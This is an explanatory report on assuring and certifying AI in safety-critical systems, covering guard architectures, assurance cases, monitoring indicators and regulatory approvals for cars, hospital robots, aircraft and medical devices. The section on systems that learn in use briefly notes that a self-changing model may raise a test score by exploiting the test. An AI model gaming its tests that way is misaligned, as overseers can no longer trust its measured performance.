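This kind of failure contributed to a death in Arizona in March 2018, when an Uber test car hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle, something else and unknown. Because the classification kept changing, the software never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same software would have had the same problem.

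The simplest remedy Bloomfield and Rushby consider is to give the guard its own conventional sensing, such as a radar that detects any solid object ahead without identifying it. But such a guard will react crudely. It may brake hard for a cardboard box that the car could safely drive over, and sudden braking can also cause accidents.

Another approach is to use two AI perception systems with different designs and training data, in the hope that one will notice what the other misses. Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to estimate how often both will fail by multiplying their failure rates, because some scenes are hard for any system. Their example is a San Francisco crash in which a human driver knocked a pedestrian beneath a driverless Cruise car, which dragged the victim along the road. Both systems' training data might lack anything like that.

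Even so, a second AI system can be useful as a middle layer. Nuclear power stations have a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that intervenes when conditions near the edge of the safe range, and a shutdown system that engineers have assured to a very high standard. The limitation system reduces how often the station has to shut down, which is disruptive and expensive. In a car, an AI safety system could notice an obstruction early and change lanes, leaving emergency braking for the few cases it misses. This middle layer makes emergency braking rare enough to be tolerable, but the safety argument still relies on the brakes.

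Perception software can also predict what its sensors should detect next and treat a large error as a warning. If a vehicle ahead suddenly disappears, the software can assume that something is blocking the view and slow down. This would not help if the software had a consistent blind spot. If it could never detect white trucks against clouds, it would not predict one either, so there would be no error to trigger the warning.

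Lastly, engineers can divide the operating envelope into small parts, which Bloomfield and Rushby call micro-ODDs, and build a simple guard for each. Radar and emergency braking may suit slow traffic, while a motorway needs a guard that detects hazards further ahead and reduces speed earlier. The hospital could use one guard for corridors and another for glass doors. Engineers also have to assure the component that recognises where the robot is and chooses the right guard. This is fairly easy in the hospital, because the glass doors do not move and the robot has a map.

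Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight arrangements and consider four strong enough for critical uses. All four include a conventional backup that does not depend on AI.

### Where no simple guard exists

Some jobs have no fallback that is both simple and useful. If a patient asks a language model whether a new symptom matters, no short program can tell whether the answer is right. The hospital could block all medical answers, but then the model would not do its job. A guard against racial bias is also hard to keep simple, since it may itself need machine learning to identify which race a decision affects.

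People can sometimes check a result without understanding how the AI produced it. Ordinary software can check whether a staff rota gives every nurse enough rest, or whether a suggested dose is above the permitted maximum. The dose check would not detect that the drug itself was wrong. For decisions about people, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest repeating the calculation with a different race or gender and comparing the results. They accept that this is weak evidence, but combined with a proper statistical test, it may be enough where mistakes do not threaten lives.

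Developers have to improve the AI itself to handle whatever these checks miss. They can write down what its perception must detect, list the mistakes that would cause harm, and collect training data to cover them. They can also train the network so that more can be proved about its behaviour. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this good practice but do not think it can yet justify relying on AI perception in a critical system.

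Waymo's record is the best evidence that they are too pessimistic. Its cars depend heavily on AI to interpret the road, and over 271.3 million miles they have been involved in far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have been. Good evidence that a car is safer than the average driver therefore doesn't require a simple guard or a complete understanding of the software.

But Bloomfield and Rushby have a stricter target, because they expect the public to demand that driverless cars be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. Human drivers in the United States have a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles, so demonstrating even the hundredfold improvement through road testing alone would take about 30 billion miles without a death, over 100 times Waymo's distance. Better AI makes dangerous situations rarer, but most of the evidence that a car meets such a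 target would still have to come from components that people can understand and verify.

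## Assembling the assurance case and keeping it current

By now the hospital has a proof about the guard's braking distance, results from thousands of staged trials and months of records from the wards. None of these is enough on its own to show that the robots meet the limit of one injuring collision per 100,000 operating hours. The assurance case is a written argument linking this evidence to that limit, so that a reader outside the project can follow the reasoning and challenge it.

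### The parts of a case

A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false, such as "the guard stops the robot before it reaches a person". Evidence is an observation, measurement or proof that supports a claim. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence justifies the lowest claims, and why those claims together justify the ones above them, up to a single top claim. An assumption is a claim that the argument depends on but does not establish, so somebody has to support it elsewhere or check it while the system is in use.

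A defeater is a reason the argument may fail. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) distinguishes two kinds. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak for its claim, for example because the testers used last year's brakes. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a video of a robot hitting a dummy. Engineers can answer a defeater by showing that it is mistaken, or by changing the system or the argument. They may also openly accept a small doubt, but the case has failed if a serious one remains.

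### A fragment of the hospital's case

The figures below are invented. In the earlier calculation, the planner and the guard together used up the whole limit, so here the planner has to do twice as well.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Within the operating envelope and in the listed configuration, the robots have at most one injuring collision per 100,000 operating hours. |
| Subclaim 1 (component) | When the planner steers a robot toward a person, the guard fails to stop it at most one time in 1,000. |
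| Evidence | 3,000 staged trials in a row without a miss, with each kind of place tested as often as it occurs in real encounters. |
| Subclaim 2 (operational loop) | The planner steers a robot toward a person at most once per 200 operating hours. |
| Evidence | Six months of records, with 120 such encounters in 30,000 hours. |
| Subclaim 3 (organisation) | The robots run only on dry floors. |
| Evidence | The cleaners' timetable, and a map that closes each corridor for an hour after mopping. |
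| Assumption | All other collisions, such as a robot reversing over a foot, injure at most one person per 200,000 hours. |
| Defeater | Visitors spill drinks, which no timetable covers, and on a wet floor the guard brakes too late. |
| Answer | The maker halves the robots' top speed to 0.75 metres per second and leaves the guard's braking distance at 3.15 metres. |

The argument is a short sum:

1/200 × 1/1,000 + 1/200,000 = 1/100,000

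Subclaim 3 does not appear in the sum, but subclaim 1 depends on it because the testers held all their trials on dry floors. The records for subclaim 2 show one encounter per 250 hours, so the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than one per 215 hours, which is just good enough.

Answering the defeater also requires a calculation. At the lower speed, on a wet floor that halves the braking, the robot travels about 0.5 metres before it stops, while the person walks 1.8 metres. Allowing for one more check, the guard must brake at about 2.6 metres, and it already brakes at 3.15 metres. Once testers have confirmed this result with real stops, the hospital can replace subclaim 3 with a claim that the robots stop in time on wet floors too. It must also check that the slower robots still make 95% of their deliveries within 30 minutes.

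### How much the evidence weighs

Evidence can fit a claim and still be nearly worthless, if it would probably have looked the same had the claim been false. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a measure that compares the two possibilities:

weight = (P(evidence if the claim is true) − P(evidence if it is false)) ÷ (the sum of the same two probabilities)

Suppose a good guard misses one person in 10,000 and a bad one misses one in 500. A good guard has a 99% chance of getting through 100 trials without a miss and a bad guard has an 82% chance, so the weight is only 0.09. Over 3,000 trials, the chances fall to 74% and 0.2%, and the weight rises to 0.99. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually want engineers to calculate these numbers. They think asking the question and answering "low" or "high" brings most of the benefit.

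The question also exposes careless wording. "The guard passed 3,000 trials" would be true even if the guard had failed 40 others. The claim has to be that it passed 3,000 in a row and that nobody left any failures out of the report.

### Three published methods

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, covers a single machine-learning component, such as the camera network that finds people for the robot's planner. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: setting the scope, writing the requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At the end of each stage, engineers fill in part of a standard argument.

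AMLAS is distinctive in requiring a traceable path from a danger in the world to the training data. In the guidance's example, a car has to identify pedestrians correctly when it is 50 metres from a crossing. The engineers turn this into a requirement for the network, which must draw a box around each pedestrian that is at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. They then have to show that the data covers the conditions of use and that the verification was independent of the development. They also log the errors they expect from the model and design the rest of the system to tolerate them. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a system that brakes for pedestrians, lists 34 pieces of documentation. AMLAS does not define how much risk is acceptable, so that has to be decided beforehand. It is also mainly for models that finish learning before they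 go into service.

UL 4600 is an American standard for whole products that operate without human supervision. It requires a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. Its distinctive requirement is that the maker link claims in the case to measurements that continue throughout the product's life. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes how the standard was extended to trucks. The standard also has long lists of points for the case to address. The lists in the first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), concern light road vehicles, so a hospital would have to adapt many of the points.

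Underwriters Laboratories, which issued the standard, says the standard sets no pass mark and no acceptable level of risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that the people who write the safety case decide what "safe" means. Two makers could therefore both conform even if one's product injured ten times as many people as the other's, so a buyer has to read the safety case's top claim as well as the certificate.

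Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, is the strictest about reasoning. In ordinary practice, subclaims may only suggest that the claim above them is true. Bloomfield and Rushby want them to guarantee it wherever possible, which forces engineers to write down assumptions they would otherwise leave unstated. In the hospital's fragment, the case would still seem plausible without the assumption about other collisions, but the argument would have a gap. The method also requires engineers to search for defeaters and record each one with its answer.

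The hospital could use all three, with AMLAS for the camera network, UL 4600 for the robot and its years of service, and Assurance 2.0 to challenge the resulting assurance case.

### Confirmation bias and false precision

People write assurance cases to show that a system is acceptable, so they tend to look for evidence that it is. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this is a natural concern and report that some critics consider confirmation bias endemic in assurance cases.

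Their first reply is independent review, though they point out that outside reviewers usually come only occasionally, and late. Under UL 4600, the assessor must be independent but can work for the same company as the developers, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's main contributors. The assessor mainly checks that the case is complete and traceable, while experts from the development team judge its technical substance. An assessor working this way would notice that subclaim 3 had no evidence, but might well accept the cleaners' timetable.

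The other reply is to make people look for faults. A second team can write a countercase, which argues that the top claim is false. This is easier than defending the claim, because one strong defeater is enough. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports two workshops held for this purpose with British defence staff and foreign experts. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) classifies defeaters from published cases, which gives a team somewhere to start, but the researchers have yet to test it with users. Bloomfield and Rushby report some success in training engineers with their ideas. This is encouraging, but a comparison of cases written with and without a search for faults would be much stronger evidence.

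It is also hard to say how much confidence a finished case justifies. If the claims are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the confidence in each. The hospital's fragment has four claims, so 95% confidence in each gives 81% for the top claim. With twenty claims, the result is 36%. A more cautious rule, which does not need independence, adds up the doubts, so twenty claims with 5% doubt each leave no confidence in the top claim. Yet few engineers would call a well-supported case with twenty claims worthless.

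More elaborate formulas have not solved the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a study in which Graydon and Holloway examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence and got implausible results from each by slightly changing its inventors' examples. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), a later paper on Assurance 2.0, holds that no single measurement can express confidence in a case.

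Somebody still has to decide whether the case is good enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a published argument that an AI model would not help criminals carry out cyber attacks. The argument included the claim that monitoring would detect every new kind of attack within a day. It listed a defeater to this claim but left open whether its writers would answer it or accept the doubt, and Assurance 2.0 sets no threshold for when such a doubt is too large. The most defensible use of the numbers is probably to find the weakest claim and improve it. The hospital should decide in advance which doubts would keep the robots out of service, because after two years of work almost any doubt will seem small.

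### When evidence expires

An assurance case covers one configuration of a system in one place, and both will change. Some of the evidence will then no longer apply, but engineers can use the structure of the case to limit retesting. They can start from whatever changed and follow the argument up to every claim that depends on it.

| Change | Evidence that expires | What the hospital repeats |
|---|---|---|
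| New guard software or brakes | Staged trials of the guard | All 3,000 trials, unless engineers prove that the change cannot affect stopping |
| New planner | Encounter records | A month of records, then fresh guard trials if encounters happen in new places |
| New floor polish | Braking distances | Measured stops on the new surface, wet and dry |
| Renamed ward | Results for spoken requests | The fifty test requests, with the new name |

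This works only if the hospital knows which version of the system it is running. UL 4600 requires the maker to tie each measurement to the version that produced it, and to consider how every update affects the measurements. Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to repeat the whole deployment stage for each update, including tests of the model inside the complete system.

Frequent updates also make past operation less useful as evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a new system needs evidence only for its first year, after which that year's operation helps to justify the next. If engineers are already 95% sure of a system, a failure-free run justifies confidence in a run ten times as long. So 6,000 hours of failure-free testing would cover the fleet's first year of 60,000 hours, and a failure-free first year would cover the next ten. After an update that might affect safety, engineers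 can no longer rely on earlier operation in this way. The reasoning also depends on the initial 95% confidence, so the hospital could use it for the guard but hardly for the planner.

### Drift without an accident

Some evidence goes out of date even when nobody has installed anything new. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, describe practical drift, in which people gradually use up safety margins to get more work out of a system. Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along the runway. Its operators let it stray a little further from the centre line so that it clears the runway sooner, nothing bad happens, and the looser limit becomes normal.

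The hospital's technicians could easily do the same. Suppose they get tired of needless stops and reduce the guard's braking distance from 3.15 metres to 2. The slower robots need only 1.6 metres on a dry floor, so months pass without trouble until they reach a wet floor, where they need 2.6. The injury count would not reveal the problem until somebody got hurt, so the hospital should monitor the setting itself.

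UL 4600 calls such a measurement a safety performance indicator. Each indicator is attached to a claim and has a threshold, and crossing the threshold means the claim is false. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, while leading indicators warn of harm before it happens. The standard does not let a maker rely on lagging indicators alone.

Denney and Pai add that an indicator needs a stated exposure, such as at most one runway overrun in a million taxiing operations. Their example is flawed because an aircraft that averaged exactly one overrun per million operations would still have two or more in 26% of such periods. Chance matters much less for a leading indicator with larger counts. At the limit in subclaim 2, the planner would steer robots toward people about 25 times a month. If the hospital sets an alarm at 35, a planner at the limit triggers it in about 3% of months,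 and a planner at twice that rate triggers it in about 99%. By contrast, injuries would occur only about once in ten months even at twice their permitted rate.

An indicator can also look normal when its claim is false, as Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. They add that a large case has too many claims for each to have an indicator, and they propose monitoring the indicators too. If a robot injures somebody in a month when every leading indicator was within its threshold, the hospital was measuring the wrong things and should add an indicator as well as repair the robot.

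### When to suspend the robots

If the robots exactly meet the limit, the fleet will average 0.6 collisions a year that cause injury. The next table compares these robots with ones that injure people five times as often.

| Injuring collisions in a year | Chance if the robots exactly meet the limit | Chance if their rate is five times the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One or more | 45% | 95% |
| Two or more | 12% | 80% |
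| Three or more | 2% | 58% |

The hospital should suspend the whole fleet after a second injuring collision within any 60,000 operating hours. One collision is weak evidence about the rate, and although three would be strong evidence, waiting for three would mean failing to stop the more dangerous robots in 42% of years. A needless suspension would take up some weeks of porters' time. The hospital should count hours rather than months because a fleet that runs less has fewer chances to hurt anyone.

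Checking every 60,000-hour stretch, rather than separate years, produces more false alarms. Over five years, robots exactly at the limit would have about a 60% chance of at least one suspension, compared with about 8% for robots four times safer than the limit. False alarms therefore mainly affect robots with no safety margin, which seems right.

The collision count is only a secondary check, because the cause of a single collision may be enough to refute the case. After the first collision, the hospital should withdraw the robot involved, save its records and find out whether the others share the fault. If the guard detected a person and did not brake, all twenty robots should stop that day. They should also stop after any severe collision, because a fleet at the limit of one severe collision per 10 million hours would have only a 0.6% chance of having one in a year.

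The hospital can respond more mildly to earlier warnings. If encounters pass the alarm level, it can slow the robots down or close the worst corridors to them while engineers investigate. It should write all these rules before the robots enter service and name a person who can stop the fleet without permission from the manager who bought it.

### Showing that a repair worked

Reliability engineers use a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, or FRACAS, to make sure that failures lead to repairs and that the repairs work. For each failure, the hospital records what happened, how serious it was, which version was running, the cause and the action taken. It also records the fleet's operating hours because, as Pan and colleagues stress, incident reports without exposure data can be used to identify causes but not to calculate rates. The hospital should record near misses too,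 which porters will report only if nobody blames them for the delay.

Pan and colleagues treat retraining a model or tightening a permission as a repair, and engineers have to show its effect by comparing failures before and after. Suppose the old software sent robots to the wrong ward on 10 of 1,000 requests and an update does so on 4 of 1,000. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would favour the new one by at least that much about 9% of the time, so the drop isn't clear evidence of improvement. If each version had handled 5,000 requests and errors had fallen from 50 to 20, there would be little doubt.

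The hospital may also have trained its nurses in the same month, and an improvement due to the training would be credited to the update. Running the old version on ten robots and the new one on the other ten over the same weeks avoids this problem. A more cautious first step is what Hawkins and colleagues call a shadow deployment, in which the new planner records what it would have done while the old one drives.

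When engineers repair a robot after an injury, the injury rate takes far too long to show whether the repair worked. They should instead measure whatever the repair was meant to change. If the guard missed people at glass doors, they need several hundred staged trials at glass doors, then a smaller set elsewhere to check whether the repair made something else worse. Some changes also need a regulator's approval before the robots return to service.

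### Models that a supplier can change

If the hospital rents its language model through a supplier's online service, the supplier may change the model without any action by the hospital. The contract should require the supplier to keep the approved version available for a stated period and to give notice before changing it. The hospital can then test the replacement while the old version is still running.

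It also needs a way to detect unannounced changes. Every night, a program could play the model 200 requests, drawn at random from several thousand recordings with known answers, and raise an alarm if the model gets three or more wrong. If the model still meets its limit of one error per 1,000, there will be a false alarm about once every two and a half years. If the error rate rises to one in 100, the program has a 32% chance of catching it each night and a 93% chance within a week. Until then, at 1,000 requests a day, about ten robots a day would go to the wrong ward, so the nightly test can't replace being notified of changes.

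If the supplier will not promise either a fixed version or a warning, the hospital cannot base a claim on the model's measured accuracy. It can still use the model if it bases the claim on something else, such as a screen where the nurse confirms the ward.

### Systems that learn in use

In its claim, the hospital states that its robots do not learn in service. If they did, each would have a different configuration after a few weeks, and the fleet's 60,000 hours a year would have to be treated as twenty separate records of 3,000 hours. By the zero-failure rule, 3,000 hours without an injury show only that a robot's rate is below one per 1,000 hours, a bound 100 times the limit. Even that bound would assume that the robot had stopped learning at the start of the 3,000 hours.

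Pan and colleagues want engineers to treat every change a system makes to itself as a new version, with independent tests, and to have a person confirm important changes. A change may damage an older skill, or raise a test score by exploiting the test. For the hospital, this would mean collecting what the robots have learned, training one new version away from the wards, and releasing it to the whole fleet after the usual trials.

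A robot can also check its own limits. Fisher and colleagues propose giving it a model of its own parts and another of the conditions under which it was certified, so that it can detect when it is about to leave those conditions. They expect it to then take some safe action, such as calling for help, but not to recertify itself. This would work better for a robot whose wheels are wearing out than for one whose judgement is changing, because the robot may be using that same judgement to check itself.

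Learning in service is safest when no safety claim depends on what the system learns. For example, a robot could be allowed to learn which lift is slow on Monday mornings, but not how closely it may pass a patient.

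## Certifying one system for one purpose

A hospital that buys robots can rarely repeat the maker's trials or check every step of its assurance case. A certificate lets the hospital rely on an assessor who has examined the evidence. What the hospital learns depends on what the assessor examined, which could be anything from a single brake to the company that built the robots.

### What a certificate can cover

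| What the assessor certifies | Example | What the buyer learns | What the buyer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A component | An emergency-stop circuit | The circuit very rarely fails when something triggers it | Whether the sensors trigger it in time |
| A product | A robot arm | The design meets the safety rules for such machines | Whether it suits the job and the building |
| A product in a stated use | Software that detects one eye disease in adults with diabetes | How well it does that job for those patients | How well it works on anyone else |
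| A development process | A procedure for training and checking neural networks | The team took steps to prevent and catch mistakes | How often the finished network fails |
| An organisation | A company's management of AI, under the standard ISO/IEC 42001 | Named people and procedures deal with AI risks | Almost everything about a particular product |

Advertising can blur these differences. Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) announces a certificate for an arm that the company promotes as using "Physical AI". The testing company SGS certified the arm against one standard for industrial robots and another for the safety-related parts of control systems. All of the arm's safety features have performance level d, which means one dangerous failure per 1 million to 10 million hours. A failure is dangerous if it would stop the feature from working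 when needed, whether or not anyone gets hurt. The rating doesn't measure how often the arm picks up the wrong part.

A certificate for a product in a stated use would be the most valuable to the hospital, because it comes closest to the hospital's own claim. A component certificate still saves work. If the robot's brakes already have one, the assessor can spend more time on the sensors.

### The route for a delivery robot

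To sell the hospital's robots in the European Union, their maker first has to work out which rules apply. That depends on the robot's purpose as well as its design. A robot that carries sealed boxes counts as a machine. If it also told nurses which patient to see first, its software would probably be a medical device, with different rules and perhaps a different assessor. In October 2026 the EU's Machinery Directive still applies to the robot, but the Machinery Regulation replaces the directive on 20 January 2027. EU rules on radio equipment cover the robot's wireless connection.

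Next, the maker finds out who may assess the robot. Makers of most machines may do it themselves, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark, so the mark alone does not show that an outsider tested the machine. Some riskier products need a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products of that type. Under the new regulation, these include safety functions that rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is unclear whether that phrase covers a network that stops learning before sale, but a maker can avoid the question by keeping machine learning out of the guard.

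The maker then assembles its evidence, usually with the help of published standards. ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots and ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, which are closer to the hospital's. Eide and Holt (2026) point out in *ARC* that such standards cover physical matters like collision forces and emergency stops, but not whether a robot recognises an instruction it should refuse. The German testing company TÜV SÜD says the ISO/IEC 22440 series, which will give requirements for AI in safety functions, is still in development. It also says there are few established procedures for turning tests of AI into evidence an assessor can use. For now, a maker whose guard relies on AI has to settle much of this with its assessor case by case.

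The assessor approves the design, refuses it, or approves it with conditions, such as use on dry floors only. The approval covers every robot of that design but not the buildings where the robots will work, so the hospital still has to check its own floors, lifts and glass doors. If the maker later changes something that could affect safety, it must tell the notified body, which decides whether the certificate still applies.

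The EU's AI Act will add duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including risk management, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that lawmakers have postponed these duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws. Eide and Holt note that working near people or in healthcare does not by itself make a robot high-risk.

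### Rules in force and rules in draft

The position differs by industry. The next table shows it as of October 2026.

| Field | In force or in use | Not yet |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery (EU) | Machinery Directive; ISO 10218:2025, as a published standard | Machinery Regulation, from 20 January 2027; ISO/IEC 22440 series, in development |
| AI in general (EU) | Other parts of the AI Act, such as its bans on certain uses | High-risk duties, from December 2027 and August 2028 |
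| Aviation | Existing safety rules, with special agreements for AI | EASA's AI trustworthiness specifications, a proposal; ED-324/ARP6983, a draft |
| Cars | UN Regulation 157; EU Regulation 2022/1426; permits in some American states | Britain's full approval scheme, planned for 2027 |
| Medical devices (US) | FDA authorisation, with change control plans | |

EASA proposed general AI specifications in November 2025. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal in 2026 would apply them to the rules for each area of aviation. When EASA (2026) described its progress to Asian and Pacific authorities in September, it listed the first proposal and a proposed third edition of its guidance, but not the second proposal. It also suggested questions authorities could ask any applicant, including what the system should not be used for and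 whether the human role is realistic when something goes wrong.

The matching technical standard is also late. ED-324, which American engineers call ARP6983, describes how to develop and check machine learning for aircraft and air traffic systems. In August 2025, the two bodies writing it, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

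*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that the first edition will cover only assurance levels C and D, which correspond to "major" and "minor" failures in aviation's severity table. The committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, where a failure could kill people. EASA also plans to exclude those levels at first, and to accept only models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service.

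One reason for the caution is that a standard check on aircraft software doesn't work for neural networks. Engineers normally test a program until they have exercised every part of its code. In a neural network, almost every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing.

American regulators started with individual applications instead of a general standard. The equipment maker Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, and deliberately chose a level D function. Collins described the network, the conditions it was meant for, its training data and test results. The FAA then agreed in writing on what evidence would show that the network met the existing rules. It did not relax those rules because the network was only one part of a larger system.

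The FAA also worries that the draft standard concentrates on how a team develops a model and gives too little attention to the finished model. It wants evidence about the model itself, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. The FAA's approach is convincing for minor failures, because about 3,000 hours of failure-free testing is enough to show that a system meets the limit of about one per 1,000 hours. For major failures, the same calculation gives 300,000 hours, so an assessor would have to rely more on the development process.

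Approval of automated cars varies even more. UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, and compares them with a model of a skilled human driver who starts braking 0.75 seconds after recognising a risk. EU Regulation 2022/1426 lets national authorities approve fully driverless vehicles after tests and an audit of how the maker manages safety. In the United States, makers certify their own cars against federal standards, none of which measures how well software drives. California issues its own permits for driverless cars. So although Waymo's low crash rate is strong evidence about its service, no federal regulator has certified the service on that basis.

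### One eye disease in one setting

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first medical AI system it had allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the images. IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the software reports either that the patient has more than mild disease and should see a specialist, or that the patient should be screened again in 12 months.

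Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe the trial in *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Ordinary clinic staff operated the cameras after four hours' training. An independent reading centre made the reference diagnosis from more detailed images. The researchers could fully compare the system's result with the reference diagnosis for 819 patients.

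The researchers had set two minimum scores beforehand:

| Measure | Minimum set in advance | Result | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of patients with the disease whom the system detects | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity: share of patients without it whom the system clears | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The system detected 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the other 621. The percentages in the table differ slightly from these counts because the researchers corrected them for the extra high-risk patients they had recruited. Both results passed, but the range for sensitivity starts below 85%, so 85% is not a proven minimum. The system produced a usable result for only 96.1% of patients, so about one in 25 would need another examination.

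A clinic can use these figures to predict how the system will perform. If 100 of its next 1,000 diabetic patients have the disease, the system will detect about 87 and miss 13. It will also refer about 84 patients without the disease to a specialist, so nearly half of its referrals will be unnecessary.

The FDA limited the authorisation to one model of camera and to adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Clinics should not use the system for patients who have symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters, or who have had laser treatment, injections or surgery on the retina. They should also not use it for pregnant patients, because retinopathy can progress quickly in pregnancy. The system does not test for other eye diseases, so a patient with a clear result may still have one.

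IDx, the maker, paid for the trial, and Abràmoff had founded the company. Such ties are normal for medical devices, and the independent diagnoses and preset minimums made it harder to produce a flattering result. A greater weakness is that the trial measured detection rather than eyesight. Patients benefit only if they see a specialist after the system refers them, which depends on the clinic.

### Approving changes in advance

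If each retrained model needed a new authorisation, makers of medical AI would either update rarely or spend much of their time on applications. Since December 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, sets out how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the risks and benefits. After approval, it may make those changes without applying again.

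Suppose a maker of eye-screening software wants to support a second camera. Its plan could require it to photograph 1,000 new patients with both cameras, meet the original minimum scores on each camera, and return to the old version if the rate of unusable images rises. Screening for a second disease would change the device's purpose and require a new application.

The FDA does not check each update before it reaches patients, so the plan works only if the maker applies its own tests honestly and keeps records that an inspector can read. This still seems better than the alternatives, because the maker has to set its pass marks before it knows how the new version performs, when it has the least reason to set them low. The hospital could likewise agree with the assessor in advance how to test its robots after a ward is renamed or a new map is introduced.

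### A yard tractor with two software paths

In early 2026 the Swiss company Embotech announced that TÜV SÜD had certified its system for driverless yard tractors, which move containers around ports and factories. An AI driving stack steers the tractors through mixed traffic, and a separate deterministic safety path can override it. This is close to the Simplex design, with the AI as the complex controller.

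Embotech says the certificate comes from an EC type-examination, in which a notified body examines a design against the EU's machinery rules. The certificate covers functional safety, electrical safety, electromagnetic compatibility and cybersecurity. The testing focused on machine-safety standards, including redundant perception, how quickly the system detects and reacts, and what happens when hardware fails.

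Other sources confirm parts of this account. The vehicle maker Terberg (2026) reported in April that ten of the planned 30 tractors were at APM Terminals' site in Rotterdam. Move It Magazine adds that the first five passed trials there in 2025, including driving in mixed traffic and reversing into parking spaces, and reports the TÜV SÜD certificate. EVMagz describes the approval as covering gated industrial sites, but attributes its main claims to Embotech. The fleet is well documented, but the details of what TÜV SÜD examined come mainly from the company that paid for the examination. A buyer should ask for the certificate and the test report behind it.

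Judging from Embotech's description, the certificate mainly supports the claim that the tractor will detect danger and stop, even if the AI makes a mistake. It does not show that the AI drives well. HTEC and Embotech (2026) draw a similar distinction, describing AI perception and planning combined with "independently certified safety systems". A tractor whose AI kept steering toward people could be safe but do almost no useful work, because the safety path would keep stopping it. After the certification, Embotech and the port operator Eurogate began a pilot in Hamburg to measure how many containers the tractors move and how often they are available for work.

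A deterministic program can still miss a person in dark clothing, so the buyer should also ask how the safety path detects people and whether it shares any sensors with the AI.

The gate around the site helps keep the tractor's operation safe by keeping out children, cyclists and most people who have not had safety training. The certificate would therefore be poor evidence that the same tractor would be safe on a public road.

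### What a humanoid's certificates cover

Humanoid robots have begun to receive certificates too. JPNN's *Pertama di Dunia, Robot Humanoid Mornine Kantongi 3 Sertifikasi Standar Uni Eropa*, an Indonesian news report from September 2026, covers Mornine, a humanoid from the Chinese company AiMOGA. The testing company TÜV Rheinland assessed it under the EU's machinery and radio directives and under EN 18031, a standard for cybersecurity and data protection. The machinery assessment included mechanical, electrical and functional safety. The report relies on a company statement, which describes Mornine as the first humanoid with all three certificates.

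These certificates are useful to a buyer because a robot that holds them should not electrocute anyone, jam the wireless network or be easy to hack. Their reported scope does not include the robot's judgement, though someone who sees "certified humanoid" may assume that an assessor has approved it. Eide and Holt give the example of a care-home resident who tells a robot, "Give me my insulin." The robot should decline, call a nurse and avoid distressing the resident, but none of Mornine's three certificates establishes whether it would.

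Even the standards for physical safety are unfinished. A wheeled robot can usually stop safely by cutting power to its motors, but a two-legged robot that does this may fall on someone. ISO is still developing a standard for robots that have to balance actively. Hsu (2026) argues more broadly in *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap* that existing robot safety frameworks suit deterministic machines in controlled environments, while developers now want to sell machines that make their own decisions in changing environments.

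### Certifying the behaviour itself

The most developed proposal is TÜV Austria's method of testing a system statistically on independent samples from its conditions of use. Schweighofer and colleagues report that the company has used criteria it has developed since 2019 to audit several systems already in use. The auditors also examine software security, ethics and data privacy, the development team's competence and the monitoring arrangements. TÜV SÜD has partnered with the testing company QuantPi, whose platform produces similar statistical results without access to a model's internal workings, so it can test models whose suppliers keep those workings secret.

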